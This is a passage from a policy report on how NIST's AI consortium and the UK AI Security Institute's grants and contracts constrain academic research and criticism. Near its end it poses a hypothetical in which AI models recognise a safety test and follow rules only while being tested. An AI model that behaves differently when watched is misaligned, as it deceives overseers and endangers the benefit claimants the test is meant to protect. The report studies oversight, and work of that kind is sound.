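Some control is justified because many members sell AI products, and a company could use its membership to imply that a government agency had approved its products. The disclaimer addresses that risk directly. NIST could also have banned any suggestion of endorsement while leaving members free to describe or criticise the consortium. The rule it chose applies equally to a professor's complaint about a badly designed test and a company's advertisement.

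The effect on an academic depends heavily on which reading is right. Under the narrow reading, she can still write freely about anything outside the consortium, but she needs NIST's permission to tell the public that her task group has ignored a serious problem. That is a real but limited loss of freedom to criticise a sponsor, and she can recover it for the future if her university resigns. Under the broad reading, a government press office would review her ordinary public writing on AI, which few universities could accept while still claiming to protect academic freedom.

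Even the narrow reading may lead people to say less than it allows. An academic who is unsure whether an article needs clearance can send it to NIST and wait, or drop it. Universities also had reason to avoid a quarrel with the administration, which had been cancelling research grants since early 2025, and their lawyers may read "appropriate action" with those cancellations in mind.

### Which universities are on the new list

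The list NIST updated on 20 October 2026 is shorter than the one it published in February 2024 but includes more universities.

| | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 225 | 190 |
| Entries for universities, colleges and their units | 38 | 44 |
| Separate institutions among these | 36 | 41 |
| Universities' share of all entries | 17% | 23% |

There are fewer institutions than entries because some universities appear twice, as Albany, Buffalo and Duquesne do on the second list.

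Eight institutions on the first list are missing from the second: Stanford, Princeton, New York University, Pittsburgh, the University of Southern California, American University, Scripps College and the Atlanta University Center Consortium. Stanford had joined through three research centres.

Thirteen universities appear only on the second list. They include Berkeley, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Virginia Tech, Northeastern, the University of Texas at Austin, Mississippi, the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and an institute for trustworthy AI at George Washington University. Two are European, Queen Mary University of London and the University of Genoa, while the first list had no university from outside the United States.

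The lists include no reasons or joining dates, so they do not show that these changes were a protest by some universities or an endorsement by others. Illinois and South Dakota, for example, are new to the list but joined while the consortium still had "safety" in its name. Other newcomers may have done the same, since membership passed 290 by the end of 2024.

A university could be missing from the list because it rejected the amendment, its lawyers had not finished reviewing it, its agreement had lapsed, or the professor who led the work had moved. NIST was still correcting names and errors in the drafts at the end of July. Accenture, Bank of America, Pfizer and Visa are also gone from the list, and they probably did not leave because of the word "fairness". Absence from the list does not imply a break with the government. In March, NIST named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological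 threats, among the outside partners that share tests or data with CAISI, but SecureBio is missing from the October list.

Total membership also fell sharply between March 2026, when NIST counted more than 290 organisations under the consortium agreement, and the October list, which contains about 100 fewer. The timing suggests that the amendment contributed, either because members declined to sign it or because they did not get round to it. An organisation that had heard little from the consortium for a year might well have let its membership lapse.

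Some campaign groups have dropped off the member list and others have joined it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research institute Data & Society and the civil rights centre of the Leadership Conference Education Fund are no longer listed. Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance remain. New members include Black in AI, the World Privacy Forum and the Future of Life Institute, whose absence had attracted comment in 2024. This is not the list one would expect if NIST were excluding organisations for their politics.

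NIST can be more selective than its rules suggest. It still promises to choose members on a "first come, first served" basis, but it now also says it will screen every applicant under "internal processes and procedures", without explaining what it looks for. About 200 organisations had applied by July 2026. NIST plans to review applications roughly twice a year, so many applicants may still have been waiting when it updated the list in October.

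NIST must also approve changes to each university's team. A professor who wants to add a doctoral student to a project has to request an amendment to the university's agreement, and the student cannot take part until NIST has signed and returned it. At the end of July, NIST was holding these requests until it had finished the current round of amendments. That delay could use up much of a student's one-year fellowship.

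### Work since August 2026

NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. By that summer, the agency had released two initial zero drafts for public comment, one on testing and one on documentation. The drafts are useful to academics inside and outside the consortium because anyone can read them and publish an objection.

The task groups' progress is much harder to follow. In May FedScoop reported that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The pages NIST updated in October list the members and areas of interest but no results. NIST promises a complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members only. Academics who receive that list need NIST to approve any text describing its contents.

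## Who chooses the research that the UK institute funds

Members of the NIST consortium cover their own costs, but AISI pays academics for their research, and whoever picks the projects strongly influences which questions about AI get studied. AISI has opened three grant programmes since 2024. It left most of the selection in the first to outside reviewers, but did more of it itself in the next two.

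### What the Haldane principle covers

The accepted rule for most university research in Britain is that researchers, not ministers, decide which proposals to fund. This is called the Haldane principle, after Richard Haldane, who chaired a 1918 inquiry into how government should work.

In February 2017 the government added the principle to a bill on universities and research. The British Academy (2017), which represents the humanities and social sciences, welcomed the change because it would leave decisions on individual proposals to people with "the appropriate expertise".

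The law guarantees less than that. Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines the principle as being that decisions on individual proposals are best made after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review. It does not specify who makes the decision, so an official who reads the reviewers' reports and then chooses which proposals to fund could claim to have followed the principle. Ministers also need only "have regard to" the principle, so they must consider it but can depart from it for good reasons.

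UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that normally funds university research. Under the same Act, the duty applies only when the Secretary of State gives UKRI a grant for the work of its research councils, sets the terms of that grant or gives UKRI directions about it. Section 103 therefore does not apply when a department pays for research from its own budget. AISI opened all three programmes while it was part of DSIT, which funded it.

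The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a transport department that wants to know whether a new type of barrier makes bridges safer has to be able to commission that specific study. AISI's grants are harder to classify. Academics propose their own projects in open competitions, as they would to a research council, but AISI also wants results it can use in its own work.

The law therefore doesn't settle whether AISI chooses projects fairly, but the Haldane principle is still a useful standard. Soft Machines' 2017 essay *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* describes a strong version and a weak one. Under the strong version, nobody outside science should steer research at all. Under the weak version, which recent governments have preferred, politicians may set the broad strategy, but peer reviewers should choose the individual projects. The weak version allows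 AISI to choose to fund research on hacking, but AISI departs from it when its own staff decide which of two hacking projects gets the money.

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and opened them that October. The budget was £8.5 million, according to Werner (2024) in *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*. "Systemic" safety means protecting the parts of society that come to depend on AI, such as hospitals, courts and power grids, rather than making the models themselves safer. Each project could receive up to £200,000. The lead organisation had to be in the UK but could pass up to 30% of the money to partners abroad.

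Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the competition for AISI. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist. Siân John, a member of EPSRC and chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel. AISI chose the final 20 projects.

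AISI had told applicants in advance that it would make the final decision. In its FAQ, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the institute wrote that it would choose proposals based on the panel's recommendations and "in line with the programme's objectives". The second condition allowed it to reject a proposal that the panel had rated highly. AISI did not publish the panel's ratings with the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

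The organisers also reserved the right to use "partial randomisation" when drawing up the shortlist, which would have let chance decide between some applications. Such a lottery limits the influence of the reviewers' and the funder's preferences. The organisers did not report whether they used one.

Until the last step, the programme worked much like a research council competition. A council would normally fund projects in the order its panel ranked them, whereas AISI could choose freely among 82 candidates that outsiders had already approved. Even if EPSRC's involvement brought the programme under section 103, which protects EPSRC and other councils, this free choice would fit the statutory definition. That definition requires only that an evaluation come before the decision, and the programme had two evaluations.

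Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. The other three went to the Alan Turing Institute, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, and a company called Newtons Tree, which studied the use of language models in clinics.

Twenty grants of up to £200,000 come to £4 million at most, less than half of the reported budget. AISI had described the grants as a first phase of exploratory work whose main purpose included finding "promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2". That second phase does not appear to have happened. By mid-2025, AISI's *Grants* page listed the programme as closed, with 20 projects under way, and did not mention larger grants. In August, AISI encouraged researchers who had not won a first-phase grant to try its newest programme, the Alignment Project. The winners had planned for a year's work with a chance of more, but the new programme covered a different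 subject.

### The Challenge Fund

The £5 million Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, three weeks after the institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presented it as support for research "critical to the UK's national security". Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. According to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, the four priority areas were safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are defences that stop people misusing a model, and control means keeping an AI system in check even if it is trying to do something its operators don't want.

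AISI ran this competition itself. Applicants submitted a short expression of interest and heard within two to four weeks whether it was shortlisted. A "Research Sponsor", an expert whom AISI assigns to a project, then spent about two weeks helping shortlisted applicants develop a full application. AISI promised a decision within another four weeks. When it described these steps on its grants page, it mentioned neither outside reviewers nor a role for UKRI.

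The Challenge Fund was faster than the Systemic grants, whose applicants waited from the autumn until the following year, a long time in a field where new models appear every few months. But it departs further from the weak version of the Haldane principle than the Systemic grants did, because the people who set the priorities also judged the applications and helped to write the successful ones. An academic who thought that AISI's own testing methods were unsound would have had to persuade AISI to fund the research to test this.

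After three months and more than a hundred applications, the institute responded to complaints by replacing payment at the end of a project with monthly payments, according to AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. It also rewrote the priority areas to match its own research agenda more closely. This gave applicants a clearer idea of what would succeed, which saves them wasted effort, but it also encourages academics to propose whatever the institute's staff are already working on.

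It is not clear who received the grants. The government had said that it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks of applications opening. The Contracts Finder notice (2025) records that the fund closed on 1 August 2025 and lists no awards. AISI does not appear to have published a list of grants like the one it issued for the Systemic grants. If it spent the whole £5 million, it must have made at least 25 grants. Without such a list, outsiders cannot check how the money was divided among the four areas, how much of it reached universities, or whether AISI funded anyone who disagreed with it.

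### The Alignment Project

The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* reduces the subject to two problems: how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems that do.

Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, usually for £50,000 to £1 million. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most doctoral students could take part only as collaborators. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, which suits laboratories that already have staff. A professor who has to hire a researcher first could spend half that time on recruitment, although AISI said it would allow for this. The other funders preferred projects of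 six months to two years.

Applicants first described their project in no more than 500 words. AISI's Research Sponsors judged these descriptions, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and a proposal had to meet all five. The timetable in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave the sponsors a week, and meeting that deadline meant judging more than 100 applications a day.

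Sponsors then worked with the shortlisted applicants on the scope, methods and budget of their full proposals. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed these proposals, because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", the tendency to favour a proposal one has helped to write. The panel sent its recommendations to a selection board, which made the decisions. AISI did not name the members of either body in its guidance.

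AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the results. Applicants were about as likely to win funding as those who applied for the Systemic grants, but most were rejected at a different stage.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Who made the shortlist | Outside reviewers | AISI's Research Sponsors |
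| Shortlisted | 82 (27%) | 101 (13%) |
| Who made the final choice | AISI, advised by an outside panel | A selection board, advised by a separate panel |
| Share of the shortlist funded | 24% | 59% |
| Projects funded | 20 | 60 |

In the Alignment Project, AISI's own experts rejected about seven in eight applicants before the separate panel saw any applications. More than half of the rest then won funding. The final stage looks more independent than in the Systemic grants, where AISI picked the winners directly, but it mattered less because the Sponsors had already made most of the choices.

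AISI can reasonably defend having its own team make the early decisions. Few people work on alignment, and AISI's specialists may judge a 500-word proposal better than reviewers from the rest of computer science, who might reject an unfamiliar idea that an expert could see was promising. But this meant that all the early decisions rested on one team's view of the field. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback, so someone whose idea the team had misunderstood would not have found out. AISI could have sent a random sample of the rejected proposals to outside reviewers to see whether they agreed.

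The UK government confirmed in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, on 19 February 2026, that new backers had raised the fund to more than £27 million and that the 60 projects came from eight countries. Neither the government nor AISI said in its announcement how much of the money went to universities. Of the three projects AISI described in detail, two are led by academics from Yale, MIT and Stanford, and the third belongs to the nonprofit LawZero. Stanford University reported two more awards to its own staff, one for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system and one for research on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

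Both announcements promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By August the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also said the first round had awarded more than £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project. The February announcements had described that sum as the total available. If the website is right, the first round used all the money the backers had pledged, which would explain why no second round opened.

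AISI has promised follow-on funding twice and apparently not delivered it either time. A researcher who uses AISI's money to build an alignment research group has to find another funder within a year or two, and the AI companies are among the most likely candidates.

### How far AISI sets the questions

A funder can influence research more by deciding which topics to advertise than by choosing among the applications. AISI called the scope of the Systemic grants "deliberately broad". It wanted to learn from academics, businesses and campaigners which problems AI would cause for society, and said it hoped to fund groups it had overlooked or underestimated.

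The funded projects cover a wider range of topics than the institute's staff would probably have thought of themselves. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London won a grant to study how workplaces can counter the risks of AI. A team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities examined the safety of AI in the public sector, and researchers at the Alan Turing Institute studied how AI-made disinformation could worsen public disorder during a security incident. Carl Macrae at Nottingham studied how to investigate accidents involving AI. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang at Oxford worked on how an AI system should act when neither of two options is better than the other.

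AISI did not drop these projects when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. By Werner's account, it made the awards in February 2025, the month of the change, and announced the grants for workers and disinformation under the new name. This complicates a common criticism of the institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from AISI's scope.

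But the researchers had written those proposals in 2024, for a competition that the institute designed under its old name. The funding it advertised afterwards is better evidence of what the change meant. The Challenge Fund kept "societal resilience" as a funding area alongside three more technical ones. The Alignment Project accepted studies of policy and governance, but only if they addressed its priorities on misaligned systems. Adam Beaumont, AISI's director, described the shift as "a clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025).

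A sociologist might want to know what happens to warehouse staff when an AI system sets their shifts. In 2024 she could have applied for a Systemic grant with the project more or less as it stood. A few months later she would have had to present it to the Challenge Fund as work on resilience or security. The Alignment Project had no obvious place for it unless she changed her research question and studied systems that pursue the wrong goal.

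Researchers had more freedom within alignment. AISI organised its priorities by discipline, from cryptography to cognitive science, and invited ideas that were not on the list. It suggested, for example, that economists might use mechanism design, the study of how rules shape the behaviour of self-interested people, to get useful information out of an AI system known to be deceptive. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant for work close to this, including what an AI system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, by contrast, proposed to test a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop and whose results should be easier to predict. In both cases the academics brought the method to a problem that AISI had defined.

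Some of the questions also came from companies. AISI suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists of open problems published by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Those lists are useful because the companies know their systems best, but the lists are less likely to cover whether a company should build a system at all.

Ministers can change AISI's priorities more easily than those of a body that Parliament created. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in the institute's mandate within 15 months and notes that no legislation established it. An academic who disagrees with new priorities therefore has no statute to appeal to.

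### Company money in the Alignment Project

AI companies help to pay for the Alignment Project. Anthropic and the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services were among the founding partners in July 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The website lists 16 backers, including the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, several philanthropic funds and UKRI, which is a funder here rather than the organiser of peer review.

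OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the whole fund and nearly half of the £12 million that the new backers added. AWS contributes free cloud computing credits for experiments, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The government and AISI gave no figures for Anthropic or Microsoft when they announced the awards.

AISI oversees the selection of projects, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps to administer OpenAI's grant. OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence the choice of projects and would only let the fund support more of the teams that had already passed review, according to Particle's brief news summary, *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing is consistent with that account, since AISI had planned to tell applicants the outcome in November 2025, three months before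 OpenAI's pledge became public.

The competition's rules were looser than OpenAI's assurance. AISI's guidance to applicants states that each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and AWS belonged to the coalition when AISI wrote this. On a plain reading, a company that makes AI models could mark down a proposal to study those models' failings, and its score could count in the final decision. When AISI announced the awards, it did not say whether either company had scored any applications. Some funders may also set their own conditions on publishing results in the grant agreement.

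The people who guide the fund also overlap with those who receive its money. A panel of expert advisers helps to shape the project's research agenda, though nothing suggests that they picked individual grants. One adviser, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which is one of the 60 winners. Another, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. AISI said that it would consider conflicts of interest from the start of the review, but the government's press release listed Bengio by his university posts and did not mention LawZero, a connection that readers needed to know about.

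The case for pooling money is strong. Company money brought the fund closer to the size the problem requires, and cloud credits let academics run experiments that few universities could afford. Pooling also makes researchers less dependent on pleasing a single company, such as OpenAI, to get more money, because they deal mainly with AISI. The fund has 16 backers, so it would shrink but survive if any one of them left. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, made the scientific argument that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

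The AI Safety Fund supports similar research with no public body between its funders and the researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it along with several philanthropists, and an independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. According to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Frontier Model Forum took over management when Meridian began to close in June 2025, so academics now apply to an association that the developers themselves founded. In Canada, by contrast, an outside research organisation, CIFAR, leads the national institute's research programme.

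The main objection is that AISI tests the models of companies that support its fund. Beaumont reports that the institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to find weaknesses in their defences against biological misuse. AISI already needs their goodwill to see new models early, and a programme it presents as one of its achievements now depends partly on their money. The grants go to outside researchers and not to AISI's testers, which limits the conflict of interest. But if OpenAI disliked a test result, it could withdraw its funding as well as early access to its models. The trade publication Capacity, in *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), connected the pledges to a wider worry about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

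Company support may also narrow the range of research that gets funded. Developers have good reason to fund alignment research, whoever does it, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. AISI's scoring guidance told applicants to consider how their research "aligns with industry or regulatory needs". The public also needs reliable AI systems, so this work is worth paying for. But studies of job losses, market power or a company's broken promises have no donors with a similar interest in funding them, and a fund that grows by attracting company money will tend to expand into the research that companies favour.

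No evidence has emerged that a company blocked or favoured a project, but outsiders cannot rule it out because AISI has not published the funders' scores. AISI could answer much of the objection by barring AI developers from scoring applications and by stating who paid for each of the 60 grants.

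## What the UK grant contract allows researchers to do and say

Once AISI has chosen a project, the researcher's university signs a grant agreement with the government. The Alignment Project's website has the standard agreement, which DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, issued for the projects it funded itself. The terms leave researchers almost entirely free to publish, but give them much less protection if the government wants to redirect their work or punish them for the results.

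The document is a template, and a university may have negotiated different terms before signing. It also looks unfinished, because many cross-references point to a nonexistent "paragraph 0" and the list of grounds for reclaiming money still has a comment attached in which an official asks whether something needs changing. The programme's other backers can use their own agreements, and without a list of who paid for each project, outsiders cannot tell how many researchers work under DSIT's terms.

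### Ownership and publication

Under clause 17.2, the university owns what its researchers produce, so the government cannot use ownership to decide who sees the results. Clause 17.3 gives the government a free and irrevocable licence to use the material to support other projects, which includes publishing and selling it. The licence does not allow the government to stop a researcher from publishing, but the government could publish her data first.

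The licence is also broader than necessary. It covers all material the university produces during the grant, whereas the UK Space Agency's template covers only material related to the funded work. The difference is probably unintentional, but a careful lawyer would ask to add the same limit.

DSIT's template has no clause requiring researchers to get approval before they publish. Like the Space Agency's template, it defines "Publication" to include a recipient's comments, but none of its clauses use the term. The definition appears to be left over from a stricter agreement. Under an optional clause in the Space Agency's template, a recipient must submit the exact wording at least ten working days before publication. The agency then has five working days to approve it, require edits or refuse with written reasons.

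Academics working under DSIT's grant terms can send a paper to a journal or speak to a newspaper without asking anyone in government for permission. They have more freedom than members of the original NIST consortium, who had to hold back joint results until NIST published.

Clause 12.1 requires secrecy only about confidential information "belonging to the Authority", meaning the department. The university owns the results, so researchers can release them, even though the contract's definition of confidential information includes "any information developed by the Parties in the course of delivering the Funded Activities", which seems to cover the research itself. Researchers cannot release an unpublished test or a draft policy that AISI has shown them unless the department agrees in writing.

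It is less clear who controls what academics and AISI staff develop together. Such joint work could easily arise, because an AISI research lead manages each grant. A team that expects to work closely with the institute should agree in writing at the start which results are its own. Most of the grant agreement is not confidential, so researchers can tell readers which terms they accepted.

UKRI paid the universities that won Systemic AI Safety Grants under its own standard terms. The AI Safety Institute told applicants that they would own their intellectual property but would have to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public. They also had to release any software under an open-source licence unless UKRI agreed otherwise.

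Under the Alignment Project template, researchers may publish but do not have to. A duty to publish protects researchers better, because one under pressure to withhold a finding can reply that her contract requires her to release it. Open-source software also lets other people continue the work if she loses her funding. Some software in this field is dangerous to release, such as a tool that defeats a model's safeguards, but the option of agreeing an exception with UKRI deals with most of that problem.

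### Advice, lobbying and the 2016 clause

Clause 5.4 bars a university from spending the grant on "paid for lobbying", which means paying an outside firm or its own staff to try to influence Parliament, government or legislation. The ban stems from a 2016 dispute, when researchers feared they could no longer use public grants to advise the government at all.

That February, the Cabinet Office's *Government announces new clause to be inserted into grant agreements* said that every new or renewed government grant would include a clause barring spending on "activity intended to influence or attempt to influence Parliament, government or political parties". The minister, Matthew Hancock, wanted to end "the farce of government lobbying government". He was responding to the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank that had campaigned against "sock puppets", its name for pressure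 groups that lobbied with public money. Organisations could still campaign with privately raised money.

Hancock's point about campaign groups was reasonable, since taxpayers should not have to fund campaigns they may oppose. But the wording also covered ordinary scientific advice, which the government usually wants. A scientist who tells a minister that a flood defence will fail is trying to influence the government.

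Bob Ward, policy director of a climate research institute at the London School of Economics, put the researchers' case to Hancock in LSE's *Exemption for universities and research institutes from new ‘anti-lobbying’ clause* (2016). He wrote that the think tank had produced no evidence of misuse by university researchers, and that successive governments had encouraged them to engage with policymakers. He feared the clause would discourage researchers from responding to consultations, parliamentary inquiries or even ministers' letters.

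Public health researchers led by Katherine Smith of the University of Edinburgh similarly objected that improving public health often depends on telling policymakers what research implies, according to Medical Xpress' *UK's anti-lobbying clause risks jeopardizing public health, warn experts* (2016). Ward's petition for an exemption had passed 10,000 signatures by the time he wrote his letter. A petition against the clause later reached 27,000 signatures, according to IChemE's *Anti-lobbying clause for academics scrapped by UK Government*.

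The government gradually backed down. The Cabinet Office first told the UK Parliament that exemptions would be rare and need a minister's approval. On 19 April the universities minister, Jo Johnson, said the government did not intend to apply the clause to the research councils, the national academies or England's main funding body for universities. Sarah Main, who ran the Campaign for Science and Engineering, pointed out in Times Higher Education's *Anti-lobbying clause* (2016) that other departments also paid for research and needed the same exemption.

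Her concern applies directly to AISI, whose Alignment Project grants come from a department rather than a research council. Other departments were slow to answer clearly. When an MP asked the environment department whether its grants to universities would be exempt, it replied only that it would follow Cabinet Office guidance, as UK Parliament's *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs* (2016) records. The government paused the clause the same day, 27 April, according to UK Government's *Update on a new clause to be inserted into grant agreements* (2016).

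In December 2016 the Cabinet Office's *New standards in government grants* described academic autonomy as "critical to the strength of science and research" and listed activities that all government research grants could pay for. DSIT copied the list almost word for word into clause 5.3 of the grant contract. An AISI grant can therefore pay for publishing and publicising results, holding public events, advising the government and preparing bids for future research grants.

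Clause 5.2 also allows researchers to respond to relevant public consultations and give evidence to select committees, the groups of MPs or peers who scrutinise the government. The ban on lobbying does not override these permissions. A researcher can use the grant to tell a committee that an AI test is unreliable, and probably to recommend a better one. She could not use it to hire a public affairs firm to win votes for an amendment. A series of private briefings for MPs just before a vote would be harder to classify.

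DSIT's version is less secure than it first appears. The list in clause 5.3 applies only if the grant manager, who works for AISI, considers the award a government research grant. It would be hard to deny that an alignment grant is one, but the funder decides. DSIT also left out the Space Agency template's exception for paid lobbying that is directly relevant to the purpose of the grant.

The third detail is that DSIT bans payments for activities of a "political" nature, whereas the UK Government's *Guidance for General Grants Minimum Requirement Six* (2025) and the Space Agency's template ban only "party political" ones. Almost any advice about AI law is political in the broad sense, though little of it supports a party.

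The 2025 guidance creates a more serious problem by restricting what recipients may do with non-government money. They may use it for any purpose, as Hancock had promised in 2016, "except where the activity could cause reputational damage to the Government". The Cabinet Office had revised the guidance to support the Civil Society Covenant, a July 2025 agreement that recognises the right of charities and campaign groups to hold the government to account. Doing so will almost inevitably damage the government's reputation at times. The Baring Foundation, a charitable funder, complained in *Foundation welcomes the new Civil Society Covenant* that the covenant had left "gagging clauses" untouched.

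### How the government can change or stop a project

Under clause 2.2, the university "may not make any changes" to the funded work. Researchers often change direction after a surprising result, but here they would need the government's agreement. Clause 2.4 allows the government to change the scope of the work or the size of the grant by giving reasonable written notice.

AISI reviews each grant every month. Under clause 6.2, the government can respond to a review by cutting the money, ordering improvements or redefining the measures of success. It must consider the researcher's views but does not have to accept them. If it then decides that progress is unsatisfactory, it can treat this as a default and stop paying. Monthly reviews are sensible for projects that may last only four to six months, since an annual review would come after the work had ended, but they also give the government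 frequent chances to steer the research.

The university carries some of the financial risk throughout, because it has to spend the money first, submit a claim the following month and then wait up to 30 days to be paid after the department approves it. A large university can easily manage this, but a small nonprofit may find it difficult.

Clauses 3.5 to 3.7 let the government refuse "match funding", which is money from another funder for the same project. This power can help academics stay independent of companies, because the government can stop an AI developer from paying for part of a publicly funded project. But the government can also refuse money from a charity without giving a reason, which would leave the project dependent on a single funder. The power does not cover funding for a researcher's separate projects.

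Clause 23.1.6 is broader and also covers the rest of the university. The government can treat it as a default if the university takes money from any organisation whose activities are likely to bring the project or the department into disrepute. The department must judge this reasonably. A large university has hundreds of funders, and the professor who runs the AISI project will not know about most of them.

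Clause 23.6 lets either side end the grant without giving a reason. The Space Agency's template does not give the university that right. The notice period is 30 working days, or about six weeks, which DSIT's covering letter shortens from the standard three months. If the grant ended early, the department would lose one project out of many, but a junior researcher could lose her job, and under clause 23.8 the government would not pay the university's costs of dismissing her. She would still have her results and could publish them.

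A university that objects has few places to complain. The agreement's dispute procedure begins with a meeting between the grant manager and the project's representative, but clause 24.2 excludes disputes about withholding money or ending the grant. The university could still go to court in England. Before signing, it could also try a feedback service that the Cabinet Office opened in late 2025. *Cabinet Office introduces grant funding feedback service for charities* (Burnett, 2025) describes the service as a route for charities whose grant terms limit their campaigning, though the official guidance offers it to grant recipients in general. The Cabinet Office has since become responsible for AISI, so it would be handling a complaint about its own institute.

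### The disrepute clause

The most worrying term is clause 23.1.9, which lets the government declare a default if, during the grant, any director or employee of the recipient acts dishonestly or negligently "or otherwise brings the Authority into disrepute". The government may then suspend payments, reduce the grant, end the agreement or demand back some or all of what it has paid, which the university must repay within 30 days.

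The recipient is the university, so the clause covers thousands of people with no part in the project. On a literal reading, a law lecturer who damaged the department's reputation over copyright policy could put a computer scientist's grant at risk. The clause has no exception for true statements. The Space Agency's template has a milder version, which requires the agency to act reasonably and covers only unfair damage to its reputation.

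| | DSIT's template | UK Space Agency's template |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before publication | Not required | Optional clause requires it |
| Harm to the government's reputation | Any employee who "brings the Authority into disrepute" | Actions that "unfairly" do so, with the agency "acting reasonably" |
| Paid lobbying | Banned | Banned unless directly relevant to the grant's outcomes |
| Other banned activities | "Political" | "Party political" |
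| Ending the grant without a reason | Either side, 30 working days | Government only, up to three months |

A university would have good arguments against the literal reading. Clause 5.3 allows the grant to pay for publishing results, and it would be odd if the government could fund an accurate paper and then reclaim the money because of it. A judge might also read "otherwise" in light of the words before it and limit the clause to misconduct. If the government considers a default fixable, clause 23.4 requires it to explain the problem and give the university a reasonable chance to fix it, although the only way to fix an accurate paper would be to withdraw it.

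The disrepute clause may also have become more sensitive since DSIT wrote it. If DSIT's agreements moved with AISI in July 2026, "the Authority" is now the Cabinet Office or its successor, so the clause protects the Prime Minister's own department instead of a technology department. DSIT's successor could fix most of the clause's problems by adopting the Space Agency's wording and stating that honest research and comment can never count as disrepute.

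### If the research embarrasses the government

In a hypothetical case, a university team has a six-month grant of £180,000, paid at £30,000 a month, to study whether AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The government allows departments to use an AI agent to process benefit claims if the agent passes a certain safety test. In the third month, the team finds that some models recognise this test and follow the rules only while taking it. A pass therefore shows very little about how the agent will treat real claimants.

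The team can post its paper online the same day. Clause 22.4 requires it to acknowledge the government's support. That may embarrass ministers, but it makes it harder for them to dismiss the team as hostile outsiders. If AISI had given the team unpublished scores from the test, the team would have to leave them out or get written consent to include them. It could still run the test on public models and publish its own scores, because information that a researcher develops independently is not confidential.

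Nothing in the agreement stops the researchers from explaining the result to journalists, other scientists or the officials who run the benefits system. They can use the grant to cover time spent giving evidence to a select committee. Clause 5.4.2 bars them from using the grant to help one part of government challenge another on topics unrelated to their research, so it does not apply here. They could not spend the grant on a campaign to have the policy withdrawn. The professor could join such a campaign in her own time, though the disrepute clause would still apply.

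The government would probably learn of the finding before the public did. Clause 2.3 requires the university to immediately report any event that threatens the project, including one that could damage the department's reputation. A cautious university might decide that this covers the finding. Even if the university decided otherwise, the team would normally mention a result this important in its monthly report. The government would have no right to block the paper, but it could tell the team that the grant was under review.

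The government might then change the project's scope to exclude further work on the benefits test. This would make it easier for the team to continue that work with a charity's money, because the government can refuse outside funding only for work within the project's scope. The government could also set new performance measures that the team was unlikely to meet, and later declare its progress unsatisfactory.

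Ending the grant would be simpler than demanding repayment under the disrepute clause, and the government would not need to mention the paper. If it gave notice at the end of the third month, the agreement would end about halfway through the fifth, and the team would lose roughly £45,000. Repayment would cost the team more, but the university could contest the demand in court, and the dispute would give the finding far more publicity. Ministers who wanted to punish the team would therefore be more likely to end the grant quietly or turn down its next application.

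These powers work mainly by making researchers nervous before they publish, because afterwards the government can take money from the team but cannot withdraw the paper. The disrepute clause applies only to conduct during the grant, so a nervous professor might wait three months and publish after the last payment. In that time, the benefits system could put an unreliable agent in charge of real people's claims. The professor would have less reason to wait if her university had already promised to cover her junior colleagues' salaries.

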